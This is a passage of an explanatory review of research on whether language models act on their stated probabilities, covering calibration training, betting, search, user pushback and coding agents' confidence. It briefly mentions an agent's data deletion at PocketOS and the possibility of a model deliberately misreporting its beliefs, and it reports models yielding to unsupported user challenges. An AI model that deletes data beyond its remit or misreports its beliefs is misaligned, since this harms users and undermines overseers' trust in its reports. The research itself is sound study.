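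Some of the belief loss comes from an ambiguity in the task. The true probability depends only on how many features are present, but the prompt didn't say so, and a model could reasonably look only at past cases with exactly the same features. When Sun and colleagues rescored the five-feature results using the frequencies in those exact matches, total regret fell by 25% on average. For GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, it fell from 0.021 to about zero, so much of that model's apparent error came from reading the data differently.

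Other experiments also find smaller gaps between stated beliefs and actions in stronger models. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a diagnosis probability and a clinical decision in separate conversations, partly because asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next. If the stated probability contained everything the model had gathered about a patient, also knowing its decision would not improve predictions of the diagnosis. The decisions did improve predictions, so they drew on information that the stated probabilities left out, but the improvement was small for the strongest models.

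Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about every case. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or a bet. The cases covered kidney disease screening, games of Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Directly stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the inferred belief, especially in capable models.

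Stating a probability before acting can help less when a model already acts on roughly the estimate it would report. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning on, it could have removed at most a residual regret of 0.0043. Most of the remaining regret on hard problems came from errors in the estimate itself.

### Four ways to train the link

Sun and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Let s be the stated probability and p the true one. They trained four separate versions for each task:

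- Belief-only training rewards a stated probability with 1 − (s − p)² and gives no feedback on decisions.
- Decision-only training rewards a choice with 1 minus its total regret and never asks for a probability.
- Separate training uses the belief reward on half of the examples and the decision reward on the other half.
- Sequential training asks for a probability and then a choice in one conversation. The probability earns the belief reward. The choice earns 1 minus the extra cost it would have, compared with the cheaper action, if s were correct, divided by the larger of the two costs.

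Suppose again that p is 0.6 and that the losses from wrongly acting and wrongly holding are 8 and 2. A model that states 0.9 and then acts gets a belief reward of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. In sequential training, acting earns the full reward of 1, because it is the right choice if 0.9 is correct. Decision-only training would give the same action 0.75. Sequential training teaches a model to choose according to its stated probability, and only the belief reward trains that probability to be accurate. Because it scores the two replies separately, it does not reward a model for adjusting its probability to suit the choice it makes next.

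There is a mathematical reason to expect belief-only training to improve decisions. Suppose someone acts whenever the stated probability s is above a threshold t, and that acting wrongly brings a loss of t and holding wrongly a loss of 1 − t. If the event does not happen, this person acts wrongly at every threshold below s, and the losses add up to s²/2, which is half the quadratic penalty of s². If the event does happen, the person holds wrongly at every threshold above s, and the losses add up to (1 − s)²/2, again half the penalty. Reducing the quadratic penalty therefore reduces the average loss over all thresholds, provided that the decision maker follows s, which belief-only training does not make the model do.

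The next table shows how much each kind of training changed Qwen's results compared with the untrained model in the same format. Negative numbers are improvements. The 95% intervals for total regret extend about 0.01 to 0.02 on either side of each estimate.

| Task and training | Belief loss | Total regret, separate conversations | Total regret, probability in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables: belief only | −0.045 | −0.031 | −0.046 |
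| Tables: decision only | −0.013 | −0.015 | −0.010 |
| Tables: separate | −0.048 | −0.042 | −0.042 |
| Tables: sequential | −0.046 | −0.041 | −0.046 |
| Hail: belief only | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Hail: decision only | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Hail: separate | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Hail: sequential | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |
| Notes: belief only | −0.079 | −0.025 | −0.037 |
| Notes: decision only | −0.035 | −0.180 | −0.073 |
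| Notes: separate | −0.069 | −0.153 | −0.089 |
| Notes: sequential | −0.076 | −0.042 | −0.114 |

Belief-only training greatly improved Qwen's hail probabilities but hardly improved its decisions in separate conversations. Its belief loss fell by 0.125, but its residual rose by 0.101, cancelling most of the benefit. Qwen apparently did not use what it had learned about estimating probabilities when it had to choose without first writing one. When it chose with the probability in view, total regret fell by 0.111. This is the experiment's best evidence for having a model state a probability first, though the extra reasoning could again account for part of the effect.

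It worked less well for the clinical notes, where Qwen's total regret fell by only 0.037 with its improved probability in view, less than half of the fall in belief loss. The share of choices that fitted the probability dropped by about 10 points. Adding the reward for following the probability, as sequential training does, raised that share by 9 points and cut total regret by 0.114. On the tables and the hail forecasts, the added reward made little or no difference when the probability was in view.

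Decision-only training had the opposite effect. On hail, it cut total regret by 0.184 when Qwen only had to choose, but by just 0.032 when Qwen had to state a probability first. The other three kinds of training cut regret by at least 0.111 in that same format, so it could have fallen further. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action without learning to estimate the probability. When asked for a probability, it gave a poor estimate and then tended to choose accordingly. These figures compare each trained model with the untrained one, so they don't show whether the same trained model would have chosen better without being asked for a probability. A developer whose agent learned its decisions directly from rewards should still test whether asking for a probability makes those decisions worse before adding the request to the prompt.

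The benefit of sequential training depended on keeping the format used in training. On the hail task, it cut regret by 0.122 when the model could see its stated probability, but by only 0.008 when it could not. In separate conversations, the share of hail decisions consistent with the stated probability fell by 33 points. A developer who trains an agent this way would have to keep asking for the probability after deployment. Separate training was the safest choice because it improved decisions on every task in both formats.

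### Another model and new decisions

Sun and colleagues repeated the training with Llama-3.1-8B and describe the results as broadly consistent. As before, decision-only training helped much more when the model did not have to state a probability, and separate training reduced total regret on every task in both formats.

The hail results, however, show that a better probability, stated just before the choice, can go with worse decisions. Belief-only training raised Llama's total regret by 0.042 even when its improved probability was in view, and sequential training raised it by 0.034. In both cases belief loss fell, but the model's choices fitted its probability less often. In separate conversations, belief-only training raised total regret by 0.228, but that figure is doubtful because the accompanying change in belief loss is −0.466 in one format and −0.053 in the other, and the two should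 be almost equal.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen on tables using only the thresholds 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, then tested it on the five it had not seen. The improvements were about as large as on the familiar thresholds. This is a mild test, because three of the new thresholds lie between familiar ones and the other two lie just outside their range. In this test, sequential training helped more in separate conversations (0.070) than with the probability in view (0.047), so it does not always help more when the probability is in view.

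A harder version of the clinical task added a third option, deferring the decision when the probability was neither high nor low. An agent that can stop and ask a person faces a similar choice. Qwen received no further training for this version. In separate conversations, decision-only training lowered its total regret by 0.123 and separate training lowered it by 0.120. With the probability in view, the reductions were 0.053 and 0.064. Sequential training again helped more with the probability in view, lowering regret by 0.060, compared with 0.039 in separate conversations.

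### Models that contradict themselves in one reply

Small models do not consistently make choices that fit their stated probabilities, even when they give both in the same reply. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on decisions drawn from 20 public datasets. In one case, a student has failed all nine courses so far, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for unneeded support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out, so the model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out above about 9%.

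When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability in the same reply, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason through the costs first reduced this to between 5% and 8% for three of the six, including the largest in each family. Most of the others still contradicted their stated probabilities often. As with GPT-5.5, stating a probability helped little unless the model also worked through what it implied.

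Yamin and colleagues also found that mentioning the costs changed the probabilities the models stated. They first asked for each probability with no costs or actions in the prompt, then asked again as part of the decision. When the models answered without reasoning, their stated probabilities moved by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between replies. The evidence was the same both times, and costs have no bearing on whether a student drops out.

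This is close to goal contamination, but the researchers measured only the size of the shifts, not their direction, so the models may have moved towards whichever answer suited a favoured action, or the extra numbers may have disturbed their estimates. Wang and colleagues had found that changing the penalty for a wrong answer barely affected stated confidence, so the problem may be specific to small models or to this kind of decision. A developer can avoid the risk by asking for the probability before the agent sees the costs, as Sun and colleagues did.

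Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on worked examples. Each example repeated the probability that the same model had given before seeing any costs, followed by the action that probability implied. The training therefore taught the models to act consistently with their own probabilities but did not correct those probabilities. Some models learned to give only the probability and the action, while others also learned to write out the calculation.

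Models made the most consistent choices after learning to write out the calculation. Three of them then contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases when the decision took a familiar form, such as buying insurance or placing a bet. What the models learned carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When training had left out a whole type of presentation, three models that wrote out the calculation did worse than they had with a simple prompt to reason. The probabilities, by contrast, stayed more stable across new presentations of the costs than across new subjects.

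Real decisions often come without stated costs, as the deletion at PocketOS did. In another test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence in half the cases. Without reasoning or training, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 93% for five of the six models. But when a single model was trained both to spot missing costs and to decide, it made worse decisions. For five of the six models, results were best when one trained model checked for missing costs and passed complete cases to another.

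### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Sun and colleagues could reward accurate probabilities because they had constructed the tasks. A more common approach trains a model on questions with known answers and rewards it for stating how likely its own answer is to be correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

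c − (q − c)².

The penalty is again quadratic, so honest confidence scores best. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p, the expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Without the separate reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error was 0.03 and its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% after ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers. On six other sets of questions, its calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, so its stated confidence was still far from reliable on unfamiliar material.

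They also separated the effect of the reward from that of the prompt. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with RLCR had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis. For developers who want confidence estimates they can act on, this is a strong argument for training the model rather than adding an instruction to the prompt.

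Damani and colleagues did not measure whether the model made better decisions when the consequences of its choices varied. In their closest test, they generated several answers to a question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote, but a program counted the votes, so the model never had to act on its own confidence. Some later work changes the reward without testing the model's decisions in this way. For example, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) scores the answer and the confidence separately, and compares the confidence partly with how often the model answers the same question correctly.

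In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a model's decision to answer a question or admit uncertainty. They first put a required confidence level, t, in the prompt and rewarded the model using the same points as Wang and colleagues' test, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model admitted uncertainty more often overall, but hardly varied its behavior with t. Wu and colleagues then trained it to state its confidence instead and used a fixed rule to withhold any answer whose confidence was below t, which worked much better.

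*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the original failure to how the training method scores attempts. For each attempt at a question, the method subtracts the average reward across all attempts at that question and divides by their standard deviation. If half of the attempts are right and half are wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for a mistake is 0.11 points (for a required confidence of 10%) or 9 points (for 90%). In most cases, the size of the penalty therefore had no effect on training. The paper's method removes the division and limits the largest penalties as training goes on. With these changes, as the required confidence rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that the paper's smaller model skipped rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%.

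They then compared this model, which decides for itself whether to answer and states no probability, with a model trained by RLCR. A program withheld the RLCR model's answer when its stated confidence was below a required level. A correct answer scored 1 minus the required level, a wrong answer lost points equal to the required level, and a skipped question scored nothing. The table shows average scores on eight pooled sets of questions, averaged again over ten required levels.

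| Training | Smaller model (4 billion parameters) | Larger model (30 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| RLCR, with a program applying the rule | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Direct training on the decision | 0.214 | 0.261 |

The models therefore did not need to state a probability to make decisions that respond to costs, and neither approach did better at both sizes. The comparison did not test whether the RLCR model can use its own stated confidence to decide what to do, which is the case that matters most for a prompt-based safeguard. The closest substitute is Sun and colleagues' belief-only training, where better probabilities improved decisions only some of the time.

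The approaches also differ in how precise a requirement they can meet. He and colleagues found that the RLCR model gave its confidence only in steps of 10 points, though its instructions allowed finer values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely reason: this kind of training can only reinforce confidence values that the model already writes. If deleting a database requires 99.9% confidence, a model that writes only 90% or 100% cannot report 99%. Direct training allowed much finer control, at least for required levels up to 95%, but it gives a supervisor no number to check.

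## Models that bet against their own forecasts

In Sun and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.5's choices mostly fitted its stated probabilities, even when it gave the two in separate conversations. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps between models' beliefs and actions when the models had to bet on real events, decide whether to search for an answer, and respond to a user who disagreed. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Depending on the test, they measured confidence by stated probabilities, the token probabilities of "true" and "false", or agreement among 100 sampled answers.

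### Working out the right bet

A model that bets against its forecast may simply be bad at betting. To check, Pal and colleagues first had the models bet on a fair coin. Each model had $100 and was shown market odds that implied either a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. At 25%, a dollar on heads pays $4 if the coin lands heads, so it returns $2 on average. A model told to maximize its expected money should put all $100 on heads.

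In other runs, the models had to maximize the expected logarithm of their money, which makes large losses count for more. The best stake is then smaller, and it depends on how far the model's belief is from the market's. One of the real questions in the main experiment was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The market gave this a 45.4% chance. Suppose a model believes the chance is 55.4%. Let p be the model's probability, m the market's, and x the share of its money that it stakes on "yes". If the event happens, each dollar staked earns a profit of (1 − m)/m dollars. If it doesn't, the stake is gone. The model should choose x to maximize

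p × ln(1 + x(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x).

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

x = (p − m) / (1 − m) = 0.100 / 0.546 = 0.183.

Under this rule, called the *Kelly criterion*, the model should therefore bet $18.30 on "yes". If the model's probability is below the market's, the same reasoning gives a stake of (m − p)/m on "no", so a model with a probability of 35.4% should bet about $22.

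GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the ideal bet every time on the coin, where the odds were known. Only Gemma ever bet on the wrong side. GPT-4o mini and Mistral missed the ideal stake by $8 to $21 when maximizing the logarithm, and Llama's errors were larger. Some of the errors in stakes may come from the prompt, which included a worked example recommending a $13.30 bet on "no" where the formula gives $40.

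### Betting on real events

Pal and colleagues then used 366 questions from Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. Each model forecast an event in one conversation. In another, it saw the market's probability and a warning that the market might be wrong, then had to place a bet.

No model bet in line with its own belief more than 79% of the time, under either goal or either way of measuring belief. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet against their own forecasts more than half the time. When maximizing the logarithm, most models' bets were further from the ideal than if they had bet nothing or treated every event as a coin flip.

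Random variation in estimates from moment to moment doesn't explain this result well, although Wolff and Folli use it to explain similar gaps in people. It could lower the match between bets and beliefs towards 50%, but not below it. Each model also tended to take the same side whether it was maximizing money or the logarithm of money, with a correlation of around 90%. Something about the betting conversation must have pushed the bets in a consistent direction.

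The market's probability is a plausible explanation for why the models bet against their own forecasts, because they saw it only when they bet. A forecaster might reasonably move partway towards the market's probability, but that wouldn't change which side to bet on. Someone who believes 70%, sees a market at 45% and lowers their estimate to 55% should still bet on "yes", with a smaller stake.

I would look more closely at the rest of the prompt. The published version for real events has only one worked example, in which someone who puts the probability ten points above the market's bets on "yes". A model that imitated it would bet on "yes" whatever its forecast. Models can also favor an action before they have considered the evidence. Okcu and colleagues studied models in text worlds with four possible moves. Before any reasoning, the models gave an average probability of 0.34 to the move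 they eventually chose, compared with 0.25 if they had no preference. When that move was to the right, the average was 0.66.

The betting prompt also told the model to form its own probability estimate before betting. Its bet may have been consistent with that new estimate while contradicting the one from the other conversation. So although the 79% figure is strong evidence against using a probability from one conversation to explain what an agent did in another, it is much weaker evidence that an agent would ignore a probability it had just written down.

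*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested how much models bet as well as which side they took. Four agents, based on Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, bet up to $100 on football matches. The correlation between stake and confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini and 0.53 for ChatGPT. The paper calls Grok's betting "Kelly-like", but the Kelly stake depends on the gap between the bettor's probability and the market's, and Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with that gap. An agent that stakes more when it is more confident can still bet badly if it ignores the market's probability. For example, someone with $100 who gives a team an 80% chance when the market gives it 79% should stake about $5, while someone who gives a team 40% when the market gives it 25% should stake $20.

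### Searching when unsure

An agent that doubts its answer can often look it up. Pal and colleagues asked the models 400 trivia questions and measured their confidence. In a separate conversation, they asked each question again and offered a search tool that would reliably give the correct answer, which the model was supposed to use only if it was unsure.

The test sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and checked whether models searched less often in the more confident groups. It didn't require models to search below any particular confidence, because "unsure" has no fixed meaning. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the search rate falls with every step up in confidence and −1 if it rises with every step. The scores were mostly positive but well below 1, and close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities. With only ten groups, a model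 whose searches were unrelated to its confidence could easily score 0.3 or −0.3 by chance.

Some newer models search much more sensibly. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on news from after their training, which they would have to look up, and on familiar facts they had learned in training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the news questions but only 2 of the 200 familiar ones. Mistral Small didn't search on 152 of 191 news questions. It declined to answer 90 of those, so it seems to have detected that it lacked the answer but still didn't use the tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also finds a gap between detecting that a tool is needed and calling it.

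The GPT-5 mini and Grok results show that a model can act on its uncertainty without first putting a number on it. Asking such a model to state a probability may do little to improve its decisions. The results aren't evidence about stated probabilities, though, because the comparison was with what the models could have known.

### Giving way to a user

In Pal and colleagues' last test, a model answered a question and the user then challenged the answer without giving evidence, for example by saying "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". A consistent model should drop answers it is unsure of more readily than answers it is confident in. The questions covered computer code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. The scores work the same way as those for searching. Pal and colleagues used sample agreement only for the open models because it requires many answers.

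| Model | Consistency with token probabilities | Consistency with sample agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.879 | not measured |
| GPT-4o | 0.836 | not measured |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.563 | not measured |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.436 | not measured |
| Mistral Small | 0.421 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.585 |

The GPT models often bet against their own forecasts but were the most consistent here, so consistency in one kind of decision evidently doesn't carry over to another.

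The choice of confidence measure can also change the sign of a model's score. On the factual questions, Llama scored −0.891 with token probabilities, which makes it look as if it was most likely to defend the answers it was least confident in. With sample agreement, it scored 0.636. The same change of measure moved Mistral's score on the science questions from −0.467 to 0.758.

I would trust sample agreement more, because the token probabilities were badly calibrated in these experiments, with an average calibration error of 0.428, compared with 0.117 for sample agreement. But sample agreement has a built-in advantage on this test, because a user who challenges an answer is more or less asking the same question again.

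### Does better calibration help?

Pal and colleagues checked whether better-calibrated models were also more consistent. Across eight combinations of test and confidence measure, consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task accuracy. In the betting test, some of the correlations with calibration were negative, so by those measures the better-calibrated models were less likely to bet in line with their forecasts.

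These figures are very rough because they come from so few models. Even if calibration and consistency were unrelated, a rank correlation across seven models would often be at least 0.4 in either direction, and the comparison using sample agreement had only three models. The two could still be moderately related, but the results show that a good calibration score doesn't prove an agent acts on its probabilities.

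### Adding a stated confidence

One of Pal and colleagues' smaller experiments comes closest to testing whether stating a probability changes what a model does next. They repeated the user-challenge test with the three open models and added an instruction to the prompt. In one version, the instruction was to end the answer with a confidence percentage, which was then visible to the model when the user challenged it. In the other versions, the instruction was either to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the rest, or to answer briefly without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how much each instruction changed the consistency scores.

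| Added instruction | Change with sample agreement | Change with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| State your confidence | +0.192 | +0.009 |
| Stick to confident beliefs | +0.120 | +0.056 |
| Answer briefly | +0.097 | +0.019 |

An instruction to answer briefly, which has nothing to do with confidence, produced half as large a gain as the 0.192 from an instruction to state confidence. About two-thirds of the 0.192 came from the science questions, where Gemma's score rose by more than 0.8 under all three instructions. Without those questions, the average changes with sample agreement were 0.08 for stating confidence, 0.02 for sticking to confident beliefs and −0.02 for answering briefly. Stating confidence still had a small advantage, but this is based on nine comparisons that varied a lot.

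Even that advantage disappears with token probabilities. Stating confidence made Mistral more consistent and the other two models less so. The instruction to state confidence may also have changed the sampled answers used to measure confidence, not just how the models reacted to the challenge.

The study's most direct test gives weak support to the idea that stating a probability makes a model's actions more consistent with its beliefs, and the models tested were small and are now old. The test also measured only consistency, and a model that gives up its doubtful answers more readily doesn't necessarily end up with better ones.

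### What a decision reveals

Pal and colleagues had to assume how a consistent model would act, for example that it would maximize its expected money. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues worked out what can be tested without knowing a model's preferences.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 40 of them with it. If the 30% reflects all the information the model uses to make the diagnoses, the disease should be equally common among the 40 and the other 60. If 20 of the 40 have the disease but only 10 of the other 60 do, the model must have used information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues call a belief *sufficient* if it leaves out no such information.

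An agent that states random numbers and acts at random satisfies sufficiency, because its actions reveal nothing about the patient. The actions must therefore also follow the stated probability. With two actions, the model shouldn't become less likely to diagnose a disease as its stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues also let the model defer, which complicates the condition slightly. Let d be how much better an action is for a sick patient than for a healthy one, and q(p) the probability of choosing that action when the stated probability is p. The sum of q(p) × d over all the actions should never fall as p rises. The model's values for d are unknown, so the test looks for any values that would make this true.

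Yamin and colleagues prove that an outside observer who doesn't know the model's preferences can't test for anything more than these two conditions. A model that meets both behaves like a roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief, but it could still be misreporting its belief on purpose.

They tried this on diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, and fever and colic in children, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't fix this, so the problem wasn't only that they were too high or too low. The table shows how much adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis. A negative figure means that adding the decision made the predictions slightly worse.

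| Model | Average reduction in error | Range across the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.9% to 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −3.5% to 22.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −0.1% to 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 5.0% to about 30% |

The gap is small on average for the strongest models, though DeepSeek-R1 has a large one, 22.4%, on heart disease. The actions did better on the other requirement, that they move in step with the stated probability. They clearly met it in 9 of the 16 combinations, and the results were compatible with it in 6 more. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated it.

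A model could fail the sufficiency test because its stated probabilities are noisy, rather than because it has information that they leave out. When the researchers repeated the same request, the stated probabilities typically varied by about 9 or 10 percentage points. If a stated probability is a noisy reading of some underlying estimate, the decision acts as a second reading, and the two together predict better than the stated probability alone. In their later training experiments, Yamin and colleagues asked for each probability five times and averaged the answers, which should remove much of this noise.

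The researchers also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reports. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, this changed the answers no more than repeating the question did. Llama's answers shifted by about 22 points, compared with about 10 from repetition. Mentioning a scoring rule in a prompt therefore seems to have no effect on capable models, though it can change weaker models' answers unpredictably.

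### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder build the noise into their method by treating every answer as an imperfect reflection of the single belief, z, that they infer for each case. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

ln[P(act) / (1 − P(act))] = α + β × ln[z / (1 − z)],

where α and β are fitted separately for each question and β is positive. The model is equally likely to act or not when the right-hand side is zero, and the value of z at that point is its effective decision threshold.

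The 16 questions included sets that posed the same decision in different words. In one version, the model had to screen a patient for kidney disease if the chance of disease was at least 20%. In another, it was offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. In a third, missing a case was 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient. All three imply a threshold of 20%.

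Smolin and Wilder illustrate the thresholds at which three models acted. The strongest of the three, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, and the wording made little difference. Weaker models were further from them, and many needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet. For the best of the nine models in the study, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

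This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probability is related to what it does, but not that the model makes the right choice. If a model was told to act above 20% but only ever did so above 50%, it would be very predictable and still fail to act for every patient in between. Pal and colleagues would count many of those choices as errors, while under Smolin and Wilder's method they would be signs of a coherent belief with an odd threshold.

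Smolin and Wilder also measured how much a model's belief changes in a fresh conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times, then asked for five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Stated probabilities and decisions usually predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning.

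### Why the studies disagree

Separate conversations therefore explain part of the gap that Pal and colleagues and Yamin and colleagues found. A model that starts its reasoning over may reach a different estimate and act on that one. Sun and colleagues found that keeping the probability in view improved an untrained model's decisions, which supports this explanation.

The age of the models also explains some of it. The newest models Pal and colleagues tested were from the Gemini 2.5 family, and Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models were more coherent on the same questions. But newer models can still fail badly. On the hardest of Wang and colleagues' tests, with penalties of 10 points or more, ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, made choices that fitted their stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time. Separate conversations can't explain this, since the models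 could state their confidence and make their choice in the same conversation.

How the instructions express the decision seems to matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues gave models a penalty and left them to work out how confident they needed to be. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to pass on a question if their confidence was below a given percentage, and the models passed more often as that percentage rose. The result could still depend heavily on the wording. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o hardly affected Gemma 3 27B, which almost never passed until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. With 13 of the 20, Gemma passed on more than 80% of questions when the required confidence was 100%.

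Kumaran and colleagues also found that confidence predicted passing when no threshold was stated. They measured GPT-4o's confidence from its token probabilities in a round where it could not pass, then gave it that option. With each extra 10 points of confidence, it was about 12 points less likely to pass. They then altered Gemma's internal activity along a direction associated with confidence, and the share of questions it passed on ranged from 66.5% to 7.0%. This shows that something inside the model controls the choice, but I am less sure that it is confidence alone. The researchers found the direction by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to passing with cases where it didn't, so the direction may also reflect a general tendency to pass.

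What a model's confidence predicts depends on how it is measured. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence, then decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". The models didn't know about the later decision when they stated their confidence. On average, stated confidence predicted that decision with an AUROC 0.16 higher than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities showed no such difference.

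Some of this is expected, because if a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain, using only the models that didn't reason before answering. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence seems to include some willingness to commit to an answer, and that willingness has little to do with whether the answer is right.

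A small action-belief gap doesn't show that a model's stated probabilities are accurate. If a stated probability partly reflects what the model is already inclined to do, the action will match it even when the evidence doesn't support that probability. For example, a coding agent that overestimates its chance of success and accepts every job would look perfectly consistent.

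## Coding agents that estimate their chance of success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model a series of paid coding jobs, asked how likely it was to succeed, and let it accept or decline. The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted many jobs they could not do.

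The researchers first measured the models' confidence before a task without asking them to make a decision based on it. Each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and attempted them in separate conversations. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

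### Nine jobs for a dollar each

In the contract experiment, a model was offered nine jobs one after another. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model gave its probability of success and then its decision in a single reply, with no reasoning allowed. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was then told whether the program had passed and how much money it had made so far. All of this stayed in the conversation for the next job.

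Barkan and colleagues drew the jobs from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. With two kinds of task and nine positions, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible orders, and each model worked through all of them. Exactly half of the jobs at each position were therefore within its reach. (For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit this pattern.)

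A model that accepts every job earns an average of

0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × (−$1) = $0.

A model with perfect foresight accepts only the half it can do and earns

0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.50 per job.

If a model accepts a share a of the jobs it can do and a share b of the jobs it can't, it earns (a − b)/2 dollars per job. A model that declines jobs at random earns nothing on average, because a and b are equal. Wrongly accepting a job loses $1 and wrongly declining one forgoes $1, so a model should accept a job only if its chance of success is above 50%.

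### Earning more by declining more

Every model's average stated probability was still above 50% at the ninth job. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate over the nine jobs, and its profit stayed close to zero. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to decline about half of its offers, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more at the end than at the beginning.

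Very little of this came from the models getting better at telling the two kinds of job apart. AUROC rose only slightly for the most successful models and did not rise at all for Sonnet 3.5.

An invented example shows how profits can grow without better discrimination. Suppose a model states 95% for 70% of the jobs it can do and for 40% of the jobs it can't, and 85% for all the others. Its AUROC is 0.65. Both estimates are above 50%, so it accepts everything and earns nothing. If a few failures lead it to accept only the jobs it rates at 95%, then a is 0.7, b is 0.4, and it earns $0.15 per job with the same AUROC. The estimates were informative from the start, but they were too high for a 50% threshold to separate the jobs. A calibrated version would state 64% instead of 95% and 33% instead of 85%, so it would make the better choices using the ordinary threshold.

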